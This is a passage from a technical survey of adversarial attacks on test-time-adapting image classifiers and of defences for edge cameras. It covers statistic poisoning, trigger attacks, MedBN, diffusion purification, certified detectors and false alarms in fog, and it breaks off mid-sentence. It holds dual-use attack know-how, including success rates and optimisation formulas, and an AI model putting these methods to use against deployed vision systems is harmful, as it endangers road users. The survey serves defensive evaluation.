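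Wu and colleagues simplified the problem by ignoring the parameter update and attacking only the statistics. Including the update took about ten times as long and usually changed the success rate by less than a percentage point. Ignoring it also means the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the model uses.

When 5% of the images in a batch were malicious, the targeted attack succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials on ImageNet, depending on the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10, the same share succeeded in 23% to 26% of trials, and the attacker needed 20% of the batch to reach 83% to 93%. The gap is likely partly because the adapted ImageNet models were much less accurate to begin with, so their correct answers were probably easier to change. ImageNet's larger images also give the attacker more pixels to alter.

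More severe corruption made the attack more successful, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model's lower confidence. The attack therefore works best in the conditions where adaptation would help a camera most.

The attacker can instead aim to cause as many errors as possible. When 10% of the ImageNet batch was malicious, this indiscriminate attack raised the error rate on benign images from 48% to 79% for a model that only recomputed its statistics. This 31-point increase outweighs the gain of a little over 12 points from adaptation, so the model would probably have done better without adapting.

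Attackers can also hide their attacks. One version of the targeted attack adds a penalty for disturbing the other benign images. On CIFAR-10, with 20% malicious images, it succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on those benign images by about two points. Wu and colleagues also disguised the malicious images by adding fog with a pattern optimised for the attack. With 20 of these images among ordinary foggy photographs in a batch of 200, the attack succeeded in 72% to 84% of trials, though each figure comes from only 25 trials. A person checking the images would have had trouble telling the two kinds of fog apart.

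These attacks assume a powerful attacker who knows the model's current parameters and can see the benign images in the batch. The indiscriminate version also uses those images' correct labels. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example, and acknowledge that an outsider would often struggle to get this information.

### Attacks that need less information

Park and colleagues tested how much an attack depends on knowing the model's current parameters. When the attacker had only the parameters from before adaptation, the success rate against TENT on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 54%, so an attacker with an out-of-date copy of the model can still do a lot of damage.

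Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, prepared malicious images on substitute models and submitted them to the real one. They attacked four methods, including TENT, and found them generally vulnerable. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, designed an attack for cases where the attacker also cannot see benign images. When they compared existing attacks under more realistic assumptions, they found adaptation more robust than earlier work had suggested. Their finding is the better guide to an attack by an outsider, while the results for the Distribution Invading Attack are closer to a worst case.

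*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack that affects only images carrying a chosen trigger, such as a small patch. The attacker knows the initial model but not the adaptation method, the current parameters or anyone else's images. The same trigger can make the model assign one label to images from many classes.

To prepare the attack, Nguyen and Nguyen repeatedly split the attacker's own images into three random groups. They add the trigger to one group, add small perturbations to another and leave the third unchanged. They adjust the perturbations so that the model gives the triggered images the target label and treats the unchanged images almost normally. Because the groups change each time, the perturbations have to work in many batches.

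These two aims nearly always conflict. In 99.9% of the steps, the gradient for staying unnoticed pointed at least partly against the gradient for a successful attack. Simply adding the two objectives reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to 38%, compared with 87% for an attack that ignored stealth. Nguyen and Nguyen instead choose each update d by solving

$$\max_d\;\min_{w\in[0,1]}\;\big(wa+(1-w)c\big)^{\top}d\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert d-a\rVert_M\le\rho.$$

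Here a is the attack gradient, c is the stealth gradient and ρ limits how far the update can differ from a. The norm M penalizes moving from a towards c more heavily when the two gradients disagree strongly. This raised the success rate to 91%.

Across the datasets, triggers and adaptation methods, the attack succeeded between 67% and 97% of the time. Without malicious images in the batch, the trigger produced the target label in less than 4% of cases. Nguyen and Nguyen also adapted Su and colleagues' attack and a 2025 attack by Rifat and colleagues to use triggers, but these versions did less well. The original attacks, which were not designed for triggers, almost never produced the target label on triggered images.

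The evidence that the new attack is stealthy is mixed. It barely changed how often the model predicted each class, so an alarm based on label counts would probably miss it. But it changed prediction entropy, and how consistently the model labeled altered copies of an image, about as much as the attack that was not designed to be stealthy.

The table compares what the attackers need. The entries for Cong, Su and Rifat and their colleagues follow Nguyen and Nguyen's comparison.

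| Attack | Knowledge of the model | View of other people's images | What the attacker can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | Current parameters | Needed | A chosen label for one image, or errors on the whole batch |
| Cong and colleagues, 2023 | Partial | Not needed | General errors |
| Su and colleagues, 2024 | Partial | Not needed | General errors, or a chosen label for images of a class |
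| Rifat and colleagues, 2025 | Partial | Not needed | General errors, or a chosen label for images of a class |
| Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026 | Initial parameters | Not needed | A chosen label for any image with the trigger |

Nguyen and Nguyen also describe the Distribution Invading Attack as affecting whole classes, but it can be more precise than that. Wu and colleagues targeted a single image and could do so without affecting most others. The newer attack's practical advance is that the attacker no longer has to see the target. Someone could wear the trigger past a camera while an accomplice supplies the malicious images, although Nguyen and Nguyen tested triggers only on existing datasets, not in front of a camera.

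### Making the statistics harder to move

An operator can partly protect against these attacks by starting with an adversarially trained model, whose activations change less when images are perturbed. When Wu and colleagues attacked such models on ImageNet with eight malicious images in a batch of 200, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower than for an ordinary model. With 32 malicious images, it was still above 70%. With adaptation, the robust models were about as accurate as the ordinary one on corrupted images, though without it they were about ten points less accurate.

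Another option is to mix the batch statistics with those from training, which the attacker can't change:

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_{\text{train}}+(1-\tau)\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+(1-\tau)\sigma^2_{\text{batch}}.$$

Setting τ to 1 blocks this attack completely but gives up the benefit of new statistics. On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues found that accuracy held up until τ reached about 0.6. At that setting, an attack using 20 malicious images succeeded against an adversarially trained model only about 20% of the time. Using only training statistics in the last few layers, where the attack has the most effect, helped further. They note that choosing τ is difficult in practice because the operator has no labelled images from the new conditions.

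Park and colleagues' method, median batch normalisation (MedBN), replaces the batch mean with the median. An attacker can move a mean as far as they like with one sufficiently extreme value, but the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. The next table applies both defences to the earlier example, assuming a benign median of about 0, a training mean of 0 and a training variance of 1.

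| Statistics | Centre | Spread | Activation of 1 becomes | Activation of −1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attacker | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mean, with attacker | 1 | 4.5 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Mixed, τ = 0.6, with attacker | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.20 | −0.48 |
| Median, with attacker | 0 | 4.6 | 0.22 | −0.22 |

MedBN's guarantee covers only the centre of the activations. Using the median keeps positive activations positive and negative ones negative, but malicious values can still squeeze them together because MedBN measures spread by averaging squared distances from the centre. A single malicious value 20 units from the centre adds 400 to the sum.

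Park and colleagues also tried measuring the spread by the median distance from the centre. This reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 3%, compared with 19% for MedBN. But on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, it raised the error rate without an attack from 67% to 85%, which is too large an increase. MedBN raised that rate only to 70%, and raised the corresponding rate on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 points.

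Park and colleagues ran the targeted attack against several methods at the highest corruption severity. The malicious share was 10% on ImageNet and 20% on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Attack success, ImageNet | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics only | 97.8% | 83.9% |
| TENT | 91.5% | 72.4% |
| ETA, which filters out high-entropy images | 94.5% | 75.1% |
| Mixed with training statistics | 32.2% | 33.9% |
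| Moving average of statistics | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| MedBN | 0.4% | 19.2% |
| Moving average with MedBN | 0.3% | 8.7% |

The moving average starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%. It did about as well as MedBN on CIFAR-10, and the two worked better together than separately. MedBN did less well against the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10, where the error rate still rose from 15% to 22%, though it reached 31% with ordinary batch statistics.

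### Which defences have faced an adaptive attack

The evidence about adversarially trained models is fairly direct, because Wu and colleagues calculated the malicious images on the robust models themselves and mostly tested models that only recomputed their statistics. If the models had also updated their parameters, the shortcut in the attack might have made them look safer than they were.

Park and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of each defence, including the mixed statistics. For MedBN, they also designed an adaptive attack that tried to keep the median of the malicious activations close to the benign median. It succeeded 7% of the time against TENT with MedBN, compared with 18% for the ordinary attack. The lower rate is weak evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, and an adaptive attack that does worse than the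 ordinary one was probably badly designed.

Gradient masking may explain part of MedBN's success. A small change to an activation doesn't move the median unless that activation is itself the median, so the gradient through the median is zero for most malicious images. The attacker still gets a gradient through the spread, but loses much of the useful information.

Nguyen and Nguyen avoided this problem by preparing their images on the original model with ordinary batch normalisation. Their attack then succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. That rate isn't directly comparable with Park and colleagues' figures, because the triggered images carry a pattern chosen by the attacker. Preparing the Distribution Invading Attack on an ordinary model and transferring it to MedBN would give a cleaner test. Until someone runs that test, an operator shouldn't rely on the 0.4% figure.

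Filtering fails even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Filters such as ETA's discard images on which the model seems uncertain, but its predictions on malicious images tend to be confident (low-entropy). In Park and colleagues' tests, malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% of the remaining images afterwards. ETA also excludes the discarded images only from the parameter update, so they still affect the batch statistics. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack succeeded at least 76% of the time against two adaptation methods that use such filters.

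Another defence averages the model's parameters over time, which limits the effect of any one batch. It cut the success rate of the trigger attack on CIFAR-10 to about 13%, but the rate rose to 41% when Nguyen and Nguyen blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images. They did not optimise the attack against the averaging, so a fully adaptive version might succeed more often.

### One camera with small, similar batches

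Most of these experiments resemble an online service that mixes images from many users. A roadside camera can't wait for 200 varied images before it warns a driver, so its batches would have to be small. Its consecutive frames also look almost the same.

Attacks can remain effective on small batches. Park and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 batch from 200 images to 16 while keeping the malicious share at about 20%, so the attacker controlled only about three images in the smaller batch. The targeted attack succeeded about 84% of the time at both sizes. The MedBN defense was less effective on the smaller batch, where the attack's success rate rose from 19% to 29%.

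Another test used batches of three street scenes, one of them malicious, on a model that labels every pixel. The model was trained on real scenes and had to adapt to computer-generated ones. The attack gave a chosen pixel the wrong label in 69% of trials, and MedBN reduced this to zero. An indiscriminate attack lowered the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 25% to 17% without MedBN, and from 24% to 22% with it. Of all the tests, this one is closest to a roadside camera, although the model was already performing poorly before the attack.

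None of these attack experiments used a stream of nearly identical frames, which can cause problems even without an attacker. If a parked lorry fills most of the view for a whole batch, its features become part of the average and normalisation partly subtracts them. A moving average over a longer period would reduce this effect but adapt more slowly when fog arrives.

An adversarial poster at the junction would appear in every frame, so every image in the batch would be malicious. The median could still withstand this, because the layer pools values across positions as well as images. In the early layers, a poster that covers 5% of each frame directly affects roughly 5% of the values. In deeper layers, each value depends on a larger part of the picture, so the poster could influence many more. Pooling across positions also means that processing one frame at a time isn't a complete protection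 if the model recomputes its statistics from that frame. A poster in one corner could still affect how the model normalises a pedestrian in another. An experiment with printed posters would show how serious this is.

How useful the attack is also depends on what else the attacker controls. Someone who can replace frames inside the roadside cabinet can delete the pedestrian from them and has little need to manipulate the adaptation. The attack is more useful if the city combines frames from several cameras on one server, because someone who controls one camera could then cause errors on another. It is also more useful if the model keeps updating its parameters, because the damage could outlast the malicious images. Regularly restoring the original parameters would limit how long the damage lasts, but the model would have to adapt again each time.

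### Models without batch normalisation

Many transformers use layer normalisation, which computes a mean and a variance within each image, so one image can't change another's statistics. The shortcut that reduced the computation needed for the Distribution Invading Attack therefore doesn't work on these models. Wu and colleagues note that the attacker must instead include the parameter update in the calculation.

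It is unclear how well that would work. The main results from Wu and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Nguyen and Nguyen all come from networks with batch normalisation. In those networks, accounting for the parameter update hardly improved the attack, which might mean that one small update gives the attacker little influence. The comparison can't confirm this, because the normalisation statistics were already such an easy target. An attacker who contributes to many successive updates could also have a larger effect than one who appears in a single batch.

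Other forms of adaptation can create the same dependence between images. For example, if an implementation of Cha and colleagues' correction for quantised transformers pools several images, one image could influence the correction applied to the others. An engineer should therefore look for any calculation that combines images, not only batch normalisation layers.

Methods that adapt to each image separately and then discard the changes avoid the problem, because each prediction depends only on its own image. According to Wu and colleagues, they usually gain less accuracy than methods that use a whole batch. Some also make many altered copies of the image, which may take too long on a small roadside computer. These methods also don't protect against an adversarial patch in the image itself.

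## Which defences can work while the system is running?

An operator can clean each image before the model processes it, look for signs of an attack, compare the model's output with earlier frames or other sensors, or retrain the model when a new attack appears. Each can help against an attacker who doesn't expect it. But adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a specific defence, have broken or weakened most of the cleaning methods that researchers have tested thoroughly, and detectors can raise far too many false alarms when the weather changes. An adversarially trained model is therefore still the safest starting point.

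### Cleaning images with simple filters

Filters that blur or compress an image may remove an adversarial perturbation, and they add almost no processing time. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.02 milliseconds per image for reducing the number of brightness levels, 0.15 for a blur and 0.74 for JPEG compression. The networks took between 390 and 844 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

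Mukta and colleagues tested six filters on 500 images that all three of their networks classified correctly without an attack. ResNet-50 uses standard convolutions, while MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 use depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately before mixing the results. Depthwise-separable convolutions need much less computation, so they are common on edge devices. The only attack was the fast gradient sign method, and the attacker didn't know about the filters. The table shows how often each filter restored the correct answer at the smallest ε.

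| Filter | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer brightness levels (4 bits) | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Strong blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Median filter | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Shrink to half size, then enlarge | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

At every larger ε, the filters restored fewer than 9% of the answers on MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the depthwise-separable design, but they tested only three networks and one attack family, so their results can't separate the effect of that design from the effects of other differences between the networks.

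The EfficientNetB0 result may have a different cause. The measured similarity between its attacked and original images was 4.56 decibels at every ε, on a scale where values above 40 mean no visible difference. Mukta and colleagues attribute the low value to the way the network rescales its input. If the rescaling also distorted the attacked images that reached the network, no filter could have restored the right answers.

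An attacker who knows about the filter can do much better. The rounding in JPEG gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can run the real filter g forwards and pretend that it does nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\approx\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

This trick, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works well when the filtered image is close to the original. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes such an attack on images of web-shop pages. Accuracy with JPEG cleaning was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the cleaning and 8.3% when they did. With random noise instead of JPEG, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test was small and didn't use camera images, but the drops are large enough that a roadside operator shouldn't rely on either method.

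### The 2022 re-evaluation

More elaborate defences solve a small optimisation problem for every image, adjusting the image or the model before giving an answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the bound was 2/255. "Model alone" is the same model without the defence.

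| Defence | What it does for each image | Original test | Re-test | Model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes features through an equation that settles at stable points | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | Corrects the activations layer by layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge defence | Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
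| Anti-adversary | Changes the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | Changes the image until two altered copies give similar outputs | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues' purifier | Changes the image in one step, guided by a second network | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-Purifier | Changes the image until a second network rates it as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
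| Contrastive reversal | Changes the image until altered copies have similar features | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adaptive denoising | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from Croce and colleagues' repetition of the original test, which had given about 50%.

Of the five defences that started from an already robust model, four made it slightly worse and one made no difference. The other four defences improved models with little or no robustness, but the best reached only 33.7%, far below what adversarial training alone achieves.

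Some of the original scores were too high because of a testing mistake. Researchers had attacked the model without its defence and then tested the defended version on the resulting images. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so many of the "attacked" images were clean. For SODEF, the attack failed against the undefended model on 53.9% of images, so more than half of the transferred images had no perturbation. The defence scored 60.9% on this set. It scored 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest perturbation found for each image, even if that perturbation had not fooled the undefended model.

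The anti-adversary defence makes a model more confident in its first answer. This flattens the scores that many attacks use but doesn't change the answer, so the defence could never have worked. Under an attack that used only the predicted labels, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence.

The measured robustness of adaptive denoising depended heavily on which gradient the attack used. The original test used BPDA, which approximates the gradient, although every step of the defence is differentiable. When Croce and colleagues used the true gradient, averaged over 200 random draws of the noise, robust accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%.

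Most of these defences would be too slow for the junction, however well they scored. A camera recording 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. If the roadside model takes 30 milliseconds per frame, the running times in the table work out to between 60 milliseconds and more than 15 seconds per frame.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since become the main tool for purification. The defence first adds noise to the incoming image x:

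$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta.$$

Here η is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the defence adds more of it. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the result.

Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and ᾱ is 0.9. A perturbation of 8/255 of the full range is then about 0.06, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The noise should mask the perturbation, but it also masks faint details, which may include a distant pedestrian in fog. The diffusion model has to fill in those details from what it learned in training.

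Attacking these purifiers takes a lot of computation, which makes published scores hard to trust. The denoising can take several hundred steps, and the attacker must also average over the random noise. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, uses 20 noise draws per attack step and measures robust accuracy on 512 images. That is a reasonable compromise, but with 512 images, sampling error alone can be about four percentage points either way, and Croce and colleagues used ten times as many draws against adaptive denoising.

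BPDA is a poor substitute for the full gradient calculation against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring and JPEG leave an image almost unchanged, so treating them as if they did nothing is a good approximation. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, and BPDA is much less effective against them.

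More careful tests have found lower robust accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one that measured only 16.8% when the testers controlled the randomness. A real attacker normally can't control it, because the device draws new noise for every image. But the result suggests that much of the protection comes from unpredictability rather than from removing the perturbation.

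A purifier can also fail against attacks that generate adversarial images instead of adding a small perturbation. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the best-known diffusion purifier (Nie et al., 2022) keeps 21.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AdvDiff, which generates its images with a diffusion model. The 2025 paper proposes a rival method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

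Speed is the other obstacle. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of adaptive attacks on compression-based purification, describes heavy computation as a major drawback of diffusion defences. Savva and colleagues report that GuardAI, the European project on edge AI, has tried to reduce it by using a method that takes larger denoising steps, then training a smaller model to imitate the original. The resulting purifier is more than 85% smaller and up to 60 times faster, including on a Jetson Xavier NX edge computer. Savva and colleagues don't give the time per image, so it isn't clear whether the purifier could keep up with a camera.

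They also report that robust accuracy rose from 55.7% to 74.3%. A smaller, faster copy is unlikely to be that much harder to fool. The attack combined BPDA with averaging over the noise, the same combination that gave adaptive denoising its inflated 69.7%. GuardAI's speed-up should make a better test practical, because an attacker can calculate the true gradient much more easily through a few steps than through hundreds. Until someone runs that test, the 74.3% is best read as an upper bound.

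### Detecting attacks

A detector has an easier job than a purifier, since it can reject an image without working out the right answer. One established method, feature squeezing, runs the model on the image before and after a simple filter and measures how much the output changes:

$$\Delta=\big\lVert p(x)-p(g(x))\big\rVert_1,$$

where p is the model's list of class probabilities. If Δ is above a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. This takes a second pass through the model, so it roughly doubles the computing time.

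Mukta and colleagues found that their filters lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images by 8 to 45 percentage points but almost never corrected an attacked image. They propose using this difference to detect attacks, but they did not test a detector, and their results don't support the rule they propose. If filtering changes clean outputs more than attacked ones, an alarm for large changes would go off mainly on clean images.

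Reversing the rule to flag unchanged answers wouldn't solve the problem. With the median filter, the model kept its answer on 55% of clean images, and the detector would reject all of them. It's also unclear how much the attacked outputs changed, because Mukta and colleagues counted only returns to the correct label. A change from one wrong label to another counted as no recovery, although a detector could have noticed it.

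The most rigorous recent detector comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. It uses the margin q, the winning class's lead. If the model has a Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε can change the gap between two class scores by at most √2Lε. A successful attack has to wipe out the original lead q(x) and then build a lead q(x̂) for the wrong class, so

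$$q(x)+q(\hat x)\le\sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

The detector can't compute q(x), because it never receives the original image. But q(x) can't be negative, so after any successful attack within ε, the margin q(x̂) is at most √2Lε. Rejecting every image with a margin that small therefore stops all such attacks. If L is 1 and ε is 0.5, the detector rejects every image with a margin of about 0.71 or less.

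This guarantee does not ensure that an accepted image has the right label, since the model can still make ordinary mistakes. An alarm also does not prove that an attack occurred.

Calculating a useful L for an ordinary network is rarely possible, so Zhang and colleagues also estimate it separately for each image. Their simpler version runs a ten-step attack on the incoming image z, within the same ε, to produce an altered copy z′. It raises an alarm if

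$$q(z)+q(z')\le\sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon,\qquad L'=\frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon},$$

where both margins refer to the label that the model gave z. Substituting L′ into the first expression reduces the whole test to q(z′) ≤ 0. In other words, the detector attacks the image itself and rejects it if the label changes. This makes sense because a successful adversarial image lies within ε of the original, which has a different label. The detector misses the attack only if its own search fails to find such a point.

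A refined version also searches for a nearby image with a larger margin. The table shows results for the refined version on ordinary ImageNet networks and for the known-L version on SortNet, a CIFAR-10 network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Network | ε (ℓ2) | Attacks rejected | Clean images rejected | Attacks rejected with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% | 100% |
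| SortNet | 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 32.8% | 80.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 72.3% |

The certificates for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are of limited use in a running system. Checking whether L′ was large enough requires the original image. Researchers have that image in an experiment, so they can count the certified rejections, but an operator doesn't have it and can't tell which rejections are certified.

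On SortNet at ε = 0.1, Zhang and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 10.5% for their detector, compared with 22.0% for one that rejects every image with a certified radius below ε. The two rules are the same according to their formulas, so the difference probably comes from a constant in the calculation.

An adaptive attack that looked for wrong answers with large margins fooled the model and got past the refined detector in at most 0.9% of attempts on ImageNet, compared with 2.8% for the simpler detector. These are good results, but a stronger attack would also try to make the detector's ten-step search fail, for example by finding images where the gradient is nearly flat.

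The perturbations in these tests are very small. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1, spread evenly, changes each by less than one brightness level out of 255. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes every colour value by half its range has a norm of about 17. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the printed jacket at the junction. An ℓ∞ version rejected 90.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255.

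On a V100, a data-centre graphics card, the simpler detector took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet photograph and the refined one took 0.42 seconds. The simpler detector could therefore check about five frames per second on this card, and would check fewer on a small roadside computer.

### False alarms in fog

Fog can trigger a detector meant to catch attacks. Cha and colleagues found smaller margins on corrupted images, so a detector that rejects images with small margins will reject more images in bad weather, even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms only on clean images, so the false alarm rate in fog is probably higher than they reported.

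Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms, because a camera records so many frames. At 30 frames per second, it records 108,000 an hour, so a rate of 0.1% means 108 false alarms an hour. If the rate rises to 5% in fog, that becomes 5,400.

Suppose an attacker is present for ten seconds (300 frames) of that hour, and the detector catches 90% of those frames. In clear weather, it would raise 270 correct alarms and about 108 false ones, so 71% of alarms would be real. In fog, it would raise the same 270 correct alarms but nearly 5,400 false ones, so fewer than 5% would be real and the operator could learn very little from an alarm.

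Raising the threshold in fog could bring the false alarm rate back to 0.1%, but the detector would then miss more attacks, and an attacker could wait for fog. The operator would also need enough foggy images known to be free of attacks to choose the new threshold. An attacker might also imitate fog to make the system switch to the higher threshold. Wu and colleagues hid an adversarial pattern in artificial fog, which suggests that this is possible.

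C-EDL, one of GuardAI's methods for estimating uncertainty, also adds computing time, because the model has to process several altered copies of each image. The copies should all have the same label, so C-EDL raises the model's uncertainty if its outputs disagree. GuardAI presented the method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. With C-EDL, the system accepted up to 55% fewer out-of-distribution images and up to 90% fewer attacked images.

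Another GuardAI method, GUIDE, adds a small network that learns from increasingly noisy examples when to be uncertain. According to Savva and colleagues, it accepted at most 5% of attacked images, at most 8% of out-of-distribution images and about 87% of ordinary ones. At the junction, rejecting the other 13% of ordinary images would remove about 14,000 frames an hour in clear weather. In fog, a method that correctly treats unfamiliar images as uncertain might reject nearly everything. This would be a sensible warning that the model is unreliable in those conditions, but it wouldn't show whether there is an attacker.

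### Checks over time and between sensors

Video gives the system more evidence than single images. At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian whose box moves two metres between frames would have to be travelling at over 200 km/h, so the box is probably wrong. Comparing boxes with the previous frame takes very little computation if the system already tracks objects.

The operator can also require several suspicious frames before raising an alarm. If 5% of frames were falsely flagged, independently of one another, at least three of any five frames would be falsely flagged about 0.1% of the time. But consecutive frames of the same fog look almost identical, so false flags will tend to cluster and the real improvement will be smaller.

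Neither check would help much against the printed jacket, because it hides its wearer in every frame and so causes no sudden jump. A fake sign on a poster also stays where a real sign would. Checks over time are more useful against attacks that work only at some angles or someone who tampers with individual frames. GuardAI plans to test these checks on drones, along with comparisons between different drones and sensors.

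A second sensor may help more, because an attack designed for one sensor often won't work on the other. GuardAI tested a detector that combines ordinary and infrared aerial images of vehicles. When the bounding boxes from the two cameras overlap by more than half, the system uses the infrared prediction. This requires a second camera and another run of the detector for every frame.

Adding the infrared camera raised mean average precision from 39.9% to 53.3% without any disturbance, but only from 16.2% to 20.9% with Gaussian noise. Its benefit therefore shrank from 13.4 points to 4.7. Savva and colleagues describe the noise as an adversarial attack, but it was not designed to fool the model. The overlap rule also can't correct a box that the ordinary camera failed to produce.

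Vehicles and drones can also use a camera to check their satellite positioning. GuardAI's system compares the camera's view with a satellite image of the vehicle's estimated position. It reduced a position error of 8 metres by more than 66%, but an error of 15 metres by only about 20%. An attacker who forges the positioning signal could therefore benefit from making the error larger, unless another check detects the sudden change in position.

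Comparing the outputs of two vision tasks on the same image is cheaper than adding a sensor. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) includes such a check among GuardAI's early designs. The check compares the boxes from an object detector with the output of a model that labels every pixel. If an area of pixels is labelled as a person but has no box, one of the two models is wrong. An adaptive attacker would try to fool both at once, which should be harder than fooling one, though perhaps not by much if the models share most of their layers.

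Rain and darkness affect cameras, radar and LiDAR differently, so sensors can also disagree when nobody has interfered with them. For example, the junction's camera might miss a pedestrian whom its LiDAR detects. The disagreement is still useful, because the system can warn drivers about the pedestrian without knowing why the camera failed.

### What the system should do after an alarm

After an alarm, Zhang and colleagues' detector gives no answer and passes the image to a fallback. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a second form of identification for access control, and a safe stop for a self-driving car. None of these transfers easily to a roadside camera. Nobody can review 5,400 frames an hour, and stopping traffic at every alarm would soon make the system useless.

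The response to alarms should depend on how long they last and whether another sensor still works. If 5% of frames trigger alarms and they are spread evenly, the system loses one frame in 20, and the tracker can fill each 33-millisecond gap from the frames on either side. The same number of alarms in one block would leave the junction without a camera for three minutes. For a short gap, the system could keep the pedestrian's last known position. For a longer one, it could rely on LiDAR or warn vehicles that someone may be on the crossing.

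These responses work equally well for fog and for an attack. An unreliable camera matters to an approaching driver whatever the cause, and the operator can look for the cause later. For that investigation, the device should save the frames around each alarm, along with the model's outputs and the readings from other sensors.

Distinguishing attacks from natural conditions such as fog matters more if the system chooses a defence automatically. GuardAI is developing a recommender that would select one according to the threat, the device's limits and the conditions. If it misclassified fog as an attack and switched on a strong filter, it could reduce accuracy further. In Mukta and colleagues' tests, filters lowered accuracy even on clean images, and a foggy image already has less detail.

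An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. If every alarm makes the system discard a frame, an attacker can make it miss a pedestrian by triggering the detector. Repeated alarms might also lead the operator to switch the detector off. The fallback therefore needs its own test against an attacker, which should measure, among other things, the time from the first suspicious frame to a safe response. GuardAI plans to measure this delay in its drone trials, along with false alarms and missed attacks.

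### Retraining as new attacks appear

Continual adversarial training retrains a deployed model on new attacks. It adds no computation per image once the new model is installed, so it suits edge devices. But it is slow, and the old model remains exposed while someone notices the attack, collects and labels examples, retrains the model on a larger computer, compresses it and sends it to the cameras.

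Li and colleagues' benchmark showed that robustness to one attack often doesn't carry over to another, which is a good reason to keep updating a model. But training only on the newest attack can make the model lose robustness to older ones, because the changes that help against the new attack may undo earlier training.

The invented model from earlier recognises pedestrians by their outline and by the stripes of the crossing. An attacker covers the stripes, so the operator retrains the model to rely on the outline. A second attacker wears a jacket that disguises the outline. If the operator now retrains on the jacket alone, the model goes back to relying on the stripes, and the first attack works again.

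Training on both attacks together avoids this. If 𝒮ₖ is the set of changes that attack k can make and wₖ is its weight in training, the operator solves

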